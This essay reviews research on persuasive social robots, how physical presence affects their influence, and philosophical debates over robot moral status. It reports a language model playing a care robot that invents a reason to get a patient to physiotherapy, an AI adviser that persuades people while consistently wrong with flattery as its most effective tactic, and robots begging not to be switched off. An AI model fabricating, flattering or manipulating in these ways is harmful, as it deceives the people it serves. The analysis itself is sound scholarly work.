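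### What works fairly reliably and what doesn't

A systematic review published in 2022 covered 60 studies from 54 papers on persuasive social robots. Robots that could interact in more ways, for instance through speech and gaze, were generally more persuasive, though gestures had only a marginal effect. People tended to follow a robot's advice more when a task was difficult, and cultural background and the presence of other people also affected persuasion.

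A robot's character had mixed effects. People tended to comply more with robots that were sociable or gave negative feedback. Making a robot more humanlike didn't reliably help, and in one study it made people more resistant. In one experiment, people were more open to a robot of the opposite apparent gender, but later work didn't fully support this finding. A robot's displays of good will can also raise suspicion. One participant told interviewers that the robot's good will was nice but they weren't sure it was sincere.

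Results were also mixed for techniques borrowed from human persuasion, such as asking for a small favour before a larger one. Over half of these techniques had at least a marginally positive effect. This is weak evidence that they work, because marginal results are often flukes and successful experiments are easier to publish than failures. Few teams had repeated each other's work, and the experiments differed too much in their tasks and measurements to compare easily.

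Most of these studies were also unlike everyday life with a robot. In 64% of them, people did artificial tasks, such as making a drink for an alien. Most took place in a laboratory, with a hidden person operating the robot, and sessions typically lasted half an hour to two hours. Only two studies followed people for longer, one for six weeks and the other for six months.

Novelty could bias such short studies in either direction. Two of the people who left NAO on wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, and an owner would soon lose that curiosity. But unfamiliarity probably also made people uneasy about having a Pepper in charge, and that unease might fade too.

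### Robots that write their own lines

A robot with a language model may say something different to everyone, which makes it hard to compare how people react. Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026), in *Never say never*, therefore fixed the person's side of the conversation. They had ChatGPT-3.5 play a social robot that was trying to get an elderly patient to go to physiotherapy. The fictional patient always gave the same four replies: not in the mood, still not up for it, knee pain, and finally a feeling of having the flu. The team generated 14 dialogues, varying the model's instructions. Some gave it an assertive or expressive personality, some mentioned the patient's age and former job, and some included the benefits of physiotherapy or the time of day.

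The model relied mainly on sympathy and the benefits of physiotherapy. In all 14 dialogues, it stopped trying to persuade the patient once the patient mentioned flu. But when the patient mentioned knee pain, it suggested an adjusted session in all but three dialogues, although it had no information that physiotherapy would help this patient's knee.

Vonschallen and colleagues conclude that the model used no manipulative tactics. But in one dialogue it made up a reason to attend the session, warning that skipping it might set back the patient's progress when its instructions didn't mention any progress. On Bridewell and Isaac's account of deception this looks like bullshitting, since the model had no information about whether the patient had made any.

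In a second study, 27 Swiss adults read five of the dialogues and rated, for each message, how far they agreed that the robot would have convinced them in the patient's position. The study therefore measured how they thought they would react and didn't test their behaviour. Messages that seemed more assertive also seemed more persuasive (a standardised coefficient of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship), and the link with expressiveness was much weaker (0.18). Giving the model a personality indirectly made it seem more persuasive (0.29), as did telling it the patient's age and former job (0.12). Giving it information about physiotherapy and the time of day made no significant difference, possibly because the model already had information about the benefits of physiotherapy.

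The result for assertiveness is weaker than it looks. One of the four statements that raters used to judge assertiveness was "The message is motivating", which is nearly the same as saying that the message is persuasive. The study also used only one or two dialogues for each kind of information, so a single well-chosen phrase could have produced the result.

The paper also labels two of its dialogues inconsistently. The text gives number 7 as the dialogue testing information about the patient and number 10 as the one testing information about the context, but the list of dialogues has them the other way round. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the analysis used the wrong labels, the benefit attributed to personal information was a benefit of knowing about physiotherapy.

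Text from a language model can change people's minds. Vonschallen and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 was better than human opponents at changing opinions in debates. A stronger test of generative robots would be to have such a model speak through a robot and record what people do.

Ghazali and colleagues designed a task for SociBot, a robot with scripted lines and a hidden operator. Participants decided five times which of three charities should receive a €1 donation, and the robot tried to change their choices. The task would also suit a generative robot, which could ask why someone preferred a charity and build its argument around the answer. Researchers could still measure the robot's influence simply, by counting how often people switched charities.

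### Complying with a robot and being misled by it

Most of these experiments measured what people did, but following the robot rarely cost them much.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What it cost to follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Action: leaving the robot on | Nothing |
| Saunderson and Nejat | Action: changing an answer | At most a little money, if the suggestion was wrong |
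| Vollmer and colleagues | Action: giving an answer aloud | Being wrong in a simple visual test |
| Hanoch and colleagues | Action: inflating a balloon | More burst balloons, but higher earnings |
| Robinette and colleagues | Action: following directions | Nothing, though some may have thought they were in danger |
| Vonschallen and colleagues | Stated guess about being convinced | Nothing |

Low stakes may lead these experiments to overstate a robot's influence, because people have little reason to resist a harmless request. They would be more likely to resist a request to buy an expensive subscription. The experiments may also understate a robot's influence, because a participant who has known a robot for ten minutes has had little time to grow attached to it. A lonely owner who has lived with one for years may be much easier to influence. Experiments like these can't show which effect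 is larger.

People can also do what a robot wants without being misled. A student can leave NAO on out of courtesy or curiosity without believing that it is afraid, and a child can repeat a robot's answer while seeing that it is wrong. The fire experiment comes closer to showing that people were misled, since those who followed a robot they had just seen fail probably overestimated it. The clearest case is the card game with the two lamps, where the losers relied on a false tip.

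Researchers could test whether a robot's plea not to be switched off works only when people believe it. In an experiment like Horstmann's, they could tell half the participants that the robot's fear is only a line in a script. If those participants switched it off as readily as people do when it says nothing, the plea's effect would depend on a false belief, and telling users the truth would protect them. If many still left it on, as the jelly-bean experiment suggests they might, the robot could influence people without deceiving them, and telling users the truth would not be enough to protect them.

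## How much a robot's physical form adds to its influence

Most experiments on persuasive robots compare two robot behaviors, or a robot with no robot. They show that a robot can influence people, but the same words from a laptop might have worked just as well. To find out what the body adds, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only what delivers them.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a robot to remind patients to take their blood-pressure pills. Comparing the robot with a text message or a recorded voice would test whether having a body matters. Showing some patients the robot on a tablet would test whether being in the room matters, and putting the same voice in a plain box on wheels would test whether looking human matters. Discussions of "embodiment" often treat these as one question, although being in the room could make a robot much more persuasive even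 if having a face added nothing.

### Throwing books away for a robot

In a 2011 experiment, Bainbridge and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's physical presence. Participants worked with a humanoid robot on simple tasks such as moving books. Some had the robot in the room with them, while others saw it on a live video feed. The researchers used separate tasks to study greetings, cooperation, trust and personal space.

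People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether or not it was in the room, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) gives the example of throwing books into the trash. People in the room with the robot also gave it more personal space and rated the interaction more positively overall in questionnaires.

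Gestures are harder to read on a flat screen, so people watching the video may have left the books alone because they weren't sure what the robot meant. The team tried another version of the video with added 3-D information to make the gestures clear, but the physically present robot still had more influence.

The pattern makes sense because nearly everyone will carry out an ordinary request whoever makes it, so physical presence can make little difference. It can make a difference when people have a reason to hesitate, and those requests are also the most relevant to manipulation. But participants lost nothing by throwing away somebody else's books, and many may have assumed that the experimenters had approved it. The result for personal space is less informative, because people can't bump into a robot on a screen.

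*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) tested the effect of physical presence with a more tedious request. Sixty people recruited at a university searched radar images for military vehicles under the guidance of a coach, who was a woman, a NAO robot or a modified Roomba. The coach was either beside them or on live video, with ten people in each combination. Participants were meant to practise until they felt ready for a test, and they saw false scores that put them just above the pass mark. The first four times they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising. The prompts grew more insistent each time and were taken from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks.

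After first asking to stop, people continued for an average of 936 seconds with the coach in the room and 700 seconds with the coach on video. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and just passed it after adjusting for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047). The gap was about four minutes, but with so few people the data fit anything from no effect to about eight minutes. The number of images they examined did not differ significantly. A third of the participants had the human coach, so the averages don't isolate the effect of a robot's presence.

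A robot's physical presence may influence people partly by making them feel watched. The paper cites earlier research in which people rated a physical robot as more watchful of their actions than a non-physical counterpart. If so, presence should affect what people do in front of the robot more than what they believe after it leaves. For example, a patient might take her pill in front of the robot but skip it the next day when the robot is gone.

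### Counting results

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works and recorded the direction of their results. Robots were more persuasive, and people saw them more positively, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen, either on video or as a virtual character modelled on the robot. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But they responded the same way to a physical robot shown on a screen as to a virtual character. Li concluded that physical presence matters, rather than physical embodiment.

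If a hospital patient sees the robot only on a tablet, it makes no difference whether the robot is real or animated. A body may still matter, because an animated character also has a visible face and can gesture. Li's comparison can't show whether either one would be more persuasive than plain text.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 experiments from 2003 to 2017 that compared a physical robot with something less embodied, usually a virtual agent. They classed 63.1% as solely positive for the physical robot and 15.4% as mixed but positive. Another 15.4% were neutral, and only 6.1% were negative. For task performance, which included compliance with a robot's requests, 37 experiments favoured the physical robot, 12 were neutral and three went against it. (The review gives the total as 57, but these add up to 52, which is also the number that fits its figure of 71.15%.)

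If a robot's body made no difference, there should be about as many results against having one as for it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 41 experiments had only positive results and three had only negative ones. Researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished, but they would have had to leave out a great many to account for this imbalance.

Neither review estimates how large the advantage is. Counting results gives a tiny effect the same weight as an enormous one, and an experiment with 20 people the same weight as one with 200. In the review by Deng and colleagues, 24 of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants. An experiment that small usually produces a statistically significant result only when the observed difference is large, so the published effects are probably exaggerated.

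A body can also be a drawback. In an experiment by Powers and colleagues, people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, possibly because the novelty of the robot distracted them. Deng and colleagues think the value of a body depends on the job. They expect a disembodied agent to be good enough for an information kiosk or for tasks that require people to reveal personal information. They see more benefit in a body for a home companion that has to maintain a relationship. If they are right, a body adds most to a robot's influence when the robot is a home companion, which is also the role in which its owner is most likely to become attached to it.

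In 2021, Roesler and colleagues studied humanlike design using meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of effects as well as their direction. According to a later review, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025), they found that the effects of humanlike design did not differ significantly between robots in the room and robots shown in other ways. A second analysis in 2023 separated subjective measures, such as ratings of how much people liked a robot, from objective ones, which observers can record directly. Physical robots scored higher on the objective measures but not on the subjective ones.

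The students whom the NAO robot touched on the hand complied with its request more often, but they did not rate the robot more highly. If physical presence works the same way, questionnaires will miss much of its effect on persuasion.

### An average close to zero

Esterwood and colleagues asked whether researchers can use videos and virtual reality instead of expensive robots. They included only studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar one on a screen or in virtual reality, so their analysis, like Bainbridge's experiment, is about physical presence. They found no significant difference in anthropomorphism, engagement or social presence (the feeling that an artificial agent is a real social actor).

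Each result is a correlation, *r*, between the version of the robot people met and how they responded. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the version made no difference. The paper doesn't explain what a negative *r* means, but it labels its results by the non-physical versions, so a negative *r* most likely means a lower score for the robot on the screen or in virtual reality. The 95% interval gives the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. When the groups are equal in size, the formula 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) converts *r* into a difference in standard deviations, which makes the width of the intervals easier to judge.

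| Outcome | Studies | Average *r* | 95% interval | Interval in standard deviations | Variation beyond chance (*I*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | −0.37 to 0.30 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 | −0.93 to 0.08 | 75% |

The interval for social presence includes both zero and an advantage of 0.9 standard deviations for the robot in the room, so the data are consistent with no difference or a large one. If the true difference were 0.9 standard deviations, the average person who met the real robot would feel more social presence than about four-fifths of the people who saw the other version.

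Failing to find a difference is therefore weaker evidence than showing equivalence. To show equivalence, researchers first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, which researchers conventionally call small, none of the three intervals would fit within it. The estimates are too uncertain to support the abstract's suggestion that non-physical robots are "viable alternatives" as a general rule.

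The last column of the table is a further reason for caution. *I*² estimates how much of the variation between the studies' results comes from something other than chance. At 64% to 79%, the studies probably weren't all measuring the same effect. Presence might help with some tasks or some people and hurt with others, and the average would hide both. (The text prints two of the underlying test statistics as 3.87 and 3.2, which would mean almost no variation. The percentages fit 38.7 and 32, so the decimal points have presumably slipped.)

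Esterwood and colleagues looked for an explanation by separating screens from virtual reality, and objective from subjective measures of engagement. None of these smaller groups showed a significant effect either. But all nine averages in the paper are below zero, though some only barely. The one for social presence on screens is −0.25, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.04. If negative values favour the physically present robot, as they seem to, all nine averages lean that way. They share many of the same studies, however, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate results would be.

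Esterwood and colleagues sorted everything the studies had measured into 16 groups and analysed three, none of which was persuasion. Finding a robot engaging doesn't guarantee that people will do what it asks, and they may comply with one they find dull. The analysis also excluded a study by Kiesler and colleagues from the results for social presence, because its effect was an outlier. In that study, people who received health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than those who received it from a video of the robot or from an on-screen agent. Excluding outliers is normal practice, and Esterwood and colleagues report that including them made no significant difference. But an analysis of social presence doesn't capture behaviour like the snack choice, which is what matters for persuasion.

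So the meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that a robot reliably seems more humanlike or engaging when it is in the room, but much less reason to doubt the evidence that people comply with it more.

### Whether it helps to look human

The radar experiment also tested appearance. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, NAO scores about 46 and the modified Roomba less than 1. Both robots used the same synthetic voice and prompts. People kept practising for 574 seconds with NAO and 588 seconds with the Roomba, compared with 1,292 seconds with the human coach.

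With 20 people for each robot, the margin of error on that comparison is more than four minutes either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It clearly had enough people, though, to detect the difference between a robot and a person. A second study with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy added Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall, in case the first two robots had been too small and cute to command obedience. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* concludes from both studies that human likeness had only weak effects on compliance.

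In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had participants command either a small humanoid or a non-humanoid robot, which objected aloud to an order. In the initial results, the humanoid appearance made no significant difference to what participants did. This fits the earlier finding that making a robot more humanlike doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. It also fits the card game in which two faceless desk lamps convinced people that the lamps had conspired against them.

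How a robot uses its body may matter more than how human it looks. In a 2012 experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues, people followed a robot's suggestions more when it used distance, gaze and gestures than when it used only its voice. The coaches in the radar experiment hardly moved, which may be why having arms and a head helped NAO so little. If so, a company could build a plain-looking but very persuasive robot, and a ban on humanlike faces would do little to prevent it.

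### Persuasion without a body

Text can persuade people even without a face or a voice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite experiments in which language models weakened belief in conspiracy theories, changed what people bought and persuaded them to give money to charity. They also cite work in which models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert consultants and debaters.

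Their own experiments tested whether people stop listening to an AI adviser that is always wrong. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model by text, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

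When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, people couldn't tell from the conversation which kind of adviser they had, and the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial with a separate group, average accuracy was 47%, about what guessing would produce. People give up an answer they are unsure of in a physics puzzle much more easily than a political conviction or their savings. But many questions people ask a companion, such as whether a friend is treating them badly, also have uncertain answers, and nobody tells them the correct one afterwards.

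In another of the experiments, the model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Conversations with the model were also substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving its answer. Flattery, which doesn't require a body, was the tactic most closely associated with success.

A fair test of how much a robot's body adds to its influence would have the same language model talk to people through a text window, a voice, a figure on a screen and a robot in the room, and then record what they did. An older tutoring experiment came close to this design. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles in one of five conditions: no advice, random advice from a robot, or personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of it or the robot itself. The robot's physical presence increased learning.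 This is good evidence that a body can make useful advice more effective, though learning to solve a puzzle isn't the same as being persuaded.

Newer studies only partly answer the question for language models. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), people who talked to a Pepper robot controlled by a language model considered its gestures and voice particularly effective. People aren't always good judges of what influenced them, so this doesn't show that they would have resisted the same arguments in writing. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared text with two kinds of voice. Which of the three people used had no significant effect on their loneliness or on how much they socialised with other people. Adding a humanlike voice may therefore do less than expected, at least for those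 outcomes. According to the paper, the effect of adding a visible figure needs to be tested separately.

On this evidence, conversational AI poses a risk of manipulation with or without a body. A body probably increases the risk, especially when the robot asks for something on the spot, but nobody has measured the increase well enough to give a figure. The number of people exposed also matters. Jones and colleagues note that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, while humanoid robots are still rare. Even if a robot were several times as persuasive as a chatbot, most manipulation by machines today would still happen on screens.

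### What only a body can do

A robot can touch people, and none of the comparisons between voices and text test the effect of touch. If a care robot takes a patient's hand while asking her to swallow a pill, she has to pull her hand away to ignore the request, whereas she could ignore a message on her phone by doing nothing.

A robot can also choose where and when to approach someone. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants who thought the experiment was over were waiting for their course credits when a robot came in with a tablet inviting them to fill in a voluntary 300-question questionnaire. A phone could have displayed the same invitation, but people can put a phone away. Refusing even a silent robot in the doorway can feel like turning away a visitor.

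People already carry phone cameras into their bedrooms and bathrooms, but a robot can move its camera into another room by itself. What it sees there could also make it more persuasive. A chatbot relies mostly on what its user tells it, but a home robot could notice that the user has stopped cooking or has had no visitors for a week, and use that to choose when to try to persuade them.

Many young children can't read, so a text chatbot can't reach them without help. A talking robot can, but so can a smart speaker. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a physical robot motivated children significantly more than the alternative in a cognitive game. In the experiment where children sometimes copied the wrong answers of three NAO robots, the robots were beside them. No other children saw the same robots on a screen, so it isn't clear how much the robots' bodies contributed. Running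 that comparison would cost little, and it would help parents and schools decide whether a robot needs closer supervision than a tablet.

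## Whether the risk of deception is a reason to deny robots moral status

*Robots Should Be Slaves*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), argues that owners should have no moral obligations to their robots. Bryson recalls working in the mid-1990s on a humanoid robot that didn't function, and being astonished when many of her well-educated colleagues volunteered that unplugging it would be unethical. If people so readily feel that they owe something to a machine, companies can take advantage of them, and it may seem safest to decide that robots have no moral status.

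The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. People credit robots with inner lives because of how the robots look and act.
2. Manufacturers can produce those looks and actions at will, and they profit from them.
3. So a robot's looks and actions are poor evidence that it has moral status.
4. Treating a robot as if it had moral status when it has none costs people something.
5. So people should withhold moral status from robots, or limit it.

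This version of the argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom defends every step. Bryson comes closest to doing so. She holds that people identify too much with machines, that companies exploit their empathy (her example is the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet), and that this wastes human time and money. But she bases her conclusion on ownership and design rather than evidence. She argues that because people decide what robots are like, they should build robots to which nobody owes anything. When she calls robots "slaves", she means servants that people own.

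Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, support the second and fourth steps. They argue that profit drives the industry and that debates about robot rights distract from the harm machines do to people. They don't need the third step, because they think a robot is not the kind of thing that could have rights or be denied them. They also reject the word "slave", arguing that nobody can dehumanise something that was never human. The third step is closest to Sparrow's remark that the robot dog AIBO merely had mechanisms for imitating emotional states.

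### What people feel and what makers gain

Bryson's story fits poorly with the first step. Her robot did nothing, and some of her colleagues had only heard about it, so its looks and actions can't have been the whole cause. She puts much of the blame on science fiction and on confusion about what makes humans special, such as the idea that anything with language must have a humanlike mind. Removing a robot's whimper wouldn't change what customers have picked up from films such as *Star Wars*.

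People can also feel for a robot without believing it has an inner life. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicks Spot, a four-legged robot, which staggers to regain its balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, thinks none of them believed that Spot could suffer. He is probably right about most of them, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. The first step would be easier to defend if it were only that people feel obligations to robots, whatever they believe about them.

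The second step is mostly true, but a profit motive doesn't show that a robot with these signs feels nothing. Breeders have given some dogs large eyes and flat faces because buyers like them, and those dogs still feel pain. A profit motive can also lead a company to suppress the signs. A company that sells housework robots gains if its customers believe they owe the machines nothing, and it could train a robot never to complain.

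### What unreliable signs prove

Danaher rejects the third step because he thinks consistent behaviour is enough evidence to decide how to treat a being. But even if the third step is right, it doesn't follow that we should deny robots moral status.

Bayes' rule shows why. The odds that a robot has moral status, once someone has heard it whimper, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

probability of a whimper if the robot has moral status ÷ probability of a whimper if it doesn't

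If engineers would make the robot whimper whether or not it feels anything, the whimper is about equally likely in both cases and shouldn't change the odds that the robot feels something. Someone who thought there was one chance in a thousand should still think so, and so should someone who thought there was one chance in five. The whimper's unreliability is a reason to ignore it, not a reason to believe that the robot feels nothing, so anyone who wants to deny the robot moral status needs some other ground for starting with low odds.

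Birhane and van Dijk's case against moral status for robots draws on phenomenology, a tradition in philosophy that starts from lived experience. In their view, being human means living in a body whose habits and skills sustain it, among other people who share its practices. Technology extends such lives, as a cane extends a blind person's reach, but it doesn't have a life of its own. If this is right, robots have no moral status, whether or not they deceive anyone. The view fits today's machines well. It is less clear why it should rule out every future machine, and Birhane and van Dijk accept that events might prove them wrong, though they doubt it.

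The third step also weakens the evidence against moral status. A company that can make a robot cry can also make it say cheerfully that it is only a machine, so neither behavior gives the owner much evidence about whether the robot has moral status.

A robot also does not lose moral status by being deceptive. A swindler who fakes tears to get an old man's savings gives his victims good reason to distrust his tears, but he is still owed a fair trial and protection from torture. With a robot, the deceiver is often the manufacturer, which makes it even harder to justify denying the robot moral status. If parents teach their daughter to fake a limp and send her out to beg, passers-by may reasonably doubt the limp, but the fraud doesn't reduce what anyone owes the child.

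### If status comes from relationships

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a robot's moral status depends on an internal property such as sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Coeckelbergh and another philosopher, David Gunkel, reject that assumption. According to Flattery's summary, they argue that philosophers disagree about which properties matter and what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have these properties. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) proposes examining moral relations and the conditions under which people ascribe moral status at all instead. On this view, a robot's moral status depends partly on how it appears to the people who live with it, so the objection that appearances are poor evidence of hidden properties does not apply.

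Gunkel also points out that men once excluded women and enslaved people from full moral consideration, and he thinks this history should make people suspicious of any limit they now set on who or what receives it. In a passage that *Sex Robot Matters* quotes, he writes that the question of machine rights requires us to "rethink the system of moral considerability all the way down".

Birhane and van Dijk find the comparison insulting. They argue that people condemn slavery because it treated humans as instruments, which robots are, and that putting women, slaves and robots in one list dehumanises the people in it. They also see no reason to treat social robots differently from other machines, since people fall in love with cars, espresso machines and houses too. The historical argument also seems weak because enslaved people could say what was being done to them and their owners had to ignore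 overwhelming evidence, whereas the evidence about robots is poor.

The relational view has a more serious problem with deception. If a robot's moral status depends on how people relate to it, a company that is good at producing attachment can also produce moral status. A robot with a sweet voice would then have a stronger claim to moral status than an ugly one with the same software, and might lose that claim when its owner got bored. *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (Sætra, 2021) questions the approach on similar grounds, since moral status based on how humans relate to robots still depends on humans. People think that a neglected dog suffers whether or not anybody is fond of it, even though Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that we can't be certain about other minds.

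### The cost of each mistake

Dennett argued that wrongly dismissing a sentient being is so bad that it is safer to be generous. Bryson answers that generosity has drawbacks too, because the time and attention an owner gives a robot could have gone to people. She would weigh these drawbacks by looking at what the owner spends on the robot, what he gives up for it, and whether he and everyone else affected are worse off. She concedes that an isolated person may be better off with a robot, as elderly people who live alone tend to be healthier with a dog.

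These harms come mostly from attachment, and people can become attached to things they know have no moral status, so declaring that a robot has none wouldn't make its owner go out more. Another of Bryson's examples is an unstaffed railway station where the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or send for a taxi. Automation causes that problem, even if no one attributes moral status to the ticket machine.

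Birhane and van Dijk give the example of Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who in 2019 described being "trapped" on the road because a delivery robot was blocking the ramp to the pavement. They say that worrying about the robot's right to be there would be like protecting the gun instead of the victim. They are right that Ackerman was the one to worry about. But moral status wouldn't have entitled the robot to block the ramp, since a dog has moral status and its owner still has to move it out of a wheelchair user's way.

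Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue more broadly, in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, that debating robot rights takes attention from people whom machines already harm through biased software, surveillance and badly paid work labelling data. They call the idea of robot rights a smoke screen and want ethicists to concentrate on limits for machines. This may be a good reason for ethicists to choose other topics, but it has no bearing on whether a particular robot can suffer.

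The opposite mistake is to deny moral status to a being that has it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way. They add that there could be artificial beings with no relevant difference from humans, and conclude that such beings would deserve similar consideration. They count only psychological and social properties as directly relevant, so having been built in a factory would not by itself justify treating a being worse. Their argument doesn't show that any existing robot deserves this consideration.

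How to weigh the two mistakes depends on what protection is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a robot has moral status, *D* the harm of wrongly denying it some protection, and *G* the harm of wrongly granting it. Granting the protection does less expected harm when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If *p* is 1%, *D* has to be more than 99 times as large as *G*. A rule against tormenting robots for fun could easily meet that condition, because people give up almost nothing by obeying it. Requiring firefighters to treat a robot like a human would not meet it, because a mistake could lead to a person's death. Nobody knows what *p* is, and an owner who adores her robot will probably overestimate it. Still, the calculation supports limiting what people owe robots over ruling out every obligation in advance.

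Bryson would rather avoid the choice. She wants builders to back up each robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a robot or a human from a fire. Bryson (2015) argues in *clones should not be slaves* that nobody should own a being with moral status, and that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they shouldn't manufacture such beings.

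That is a sensible aim, but builders can achieve it reliably only if they know what gives a being moral status. Backups would make a robot replaceable, but they wouldn't remove any capacity it had to suffer. Bryson replies that a robot can't mind frustration unless somebody programs it to. This was easier to believe when people wrote a robot's behaviour line by line than it is when a system learns from vast amounts of human writing. If a company accidentally built a robot with moral status, Bryson's own principle would forbid anyone to own it. Her argument is about what to build, and it doesn't justify denying moral status to a being that has it.

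### Protecting robots that feel nothing

Some writers would protect robots even if the robots only seem to feel. Darling (2015), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, makes a case for protection that covers such machines. She compares the film *Blade Runner*, in which androids have humanlike emotions, with the novel it is based on, in which the main character falls in love with an android that only pretends to love him back.

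She adapts it from Immanuel Kant, who thought that only rational, autonomous beings have moral status. In his view, a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work doesn't wrong the dog, but he damages his own humanity, and people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Flattery sets out the version for robots:

1. If people regularly treat robots that seem sentient badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
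2. People should avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people should avoid treating such robots badly.

Here, people's readiness to respond to fake signs is a reason to protect robots, though it earlier seemed a reason to deny them moral status. Even Birhane and van Dijk accept part of this argument. They compare people who mistreat robots to the participants in Milgram's obedience experiments, some of whom feared afterwards that they had killed a man. The experiments harmed the participants, though not the actor who screamed, and a society might reasonably reject such a practice for the participants' sake.

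Paula Sweeney, another philosopher, objects that people believe a dog yelps from pain but don't believe this of a robot, so a habit of kicking robots needn't carry over to anything that feels. Flattery replies that moral reactions often ignore beliefs. Darling ran workshops in which groups played with robot baby dinosaurs called Pleos for about 45 minutes. She then told the groups to punish the Pleos and finally to destroy them. Every participant refused to destroy one, despite believing it wasn't sentient.

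The workshops show that people have the reaction, but it doesn't follow that overriding it makes them treat humans more harshly, which the argument also requires. Surgeons learn to override a strong reluctance to cut people open without becoming more likely to attack people. According to Flattery, no known study has found a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating humans.

Research on violent video games is the closest thing to a test of whether abusing robots makes people more likely to abuse humans. The American Psychological Association's 2020 summary found an association with aggression and lower empathy, though other studies found none, and nobody has established a link to real violence. Flattery instead compares abusing robots to abusing animals, since both have bodies and people who abuse animals are more likely to abuse humans. But a lack of empathy could cause the abuse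 of both animals and humans. The comparison also assumes that Sweeney's objection has been answered, because someone who tortures a cat knows that the cat is in pain.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that protecting robots for the sake of humans doesn't really give the robots a right. They are correct, but this isn't a problem for someone who thinks robots have no interests to protect. A more practical difficulty is that many other things make people treat each other worse, including drinking and stressful police work, and few people would ban them all. Flattery thinks this leaves room for modest rules about the most lifelike robots.

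He is more troubled by an objection of his own, that the argument would protect the machines that create the risk. If lifelike robots may corrupt how people treat one another, it would be better to make fewer of them, or make them seem less sentient, than to build them and then pass laws to protect them. He accepts exceptions, such as when a lifelike robot can provide important health care that a plainer one can't.

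Manufacturers could also abuse such laws. Some people already hesitate to switch off a robot that begs them not to, and a company could tell owners that cancelling a subscription is cruel. Any protection based on Kant's argument should therefore cover gratuitous violence and leave owners free to switch their robots off.

### Robots designed to want to serve

If a robot did have moral status, its makers might be manipulating the robot as well as its owner. Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes artificial persons to order from metal and plastic or from biological molecules, and lets the buyer choose from a wide range of built-in appetites. Petersen defends ordering a person who wants to serve, and argues that the servant isn't harmed.

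Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, takes the case at its most favourable. The servant has everything that a human's moral status requires. Its desire to serve is about as strong as a human's desire for food and drink, so it can resist only with great effort, and serving gives it enormous satisfaction. It is hard to identify a victim. With different programming this particular servant might never have existed, and its life is worth living. (Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.)

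In earlier work, Chomanski argued that making the servant is still wrong because its makers show the vice of manipulativeness. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange matters so that others do what he wants. Programmers who build in an overwhelming desire to serve show this vice by assuming that the servant's choice of life is theirs to make, even if the servant remains autonomous and nobody is worse off. This definition of manipulation doesn't require that anyone be tricked or pressured, unlike the definitions that apply to a robot's influence on its user.

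The philosopher Maciej Musiał extends the charge beyond servants to artificial workers who earn wages, can resign, and have a life and desires outside their jobs. He finds the same vice here in a milder form, because the makers still chose the workers' desire to work for the sake of income. Parents can avoid the vice by explaining and persuading, which respects a child's ability to reason, whereas a programmer installs the desire. Musiał sees only two ways for makers to avoid it. They can give the artificial person no built-in desires, or they can let an unpredictable algorithm pick them. In either case, the person must be able to reflect on its desires and change them.

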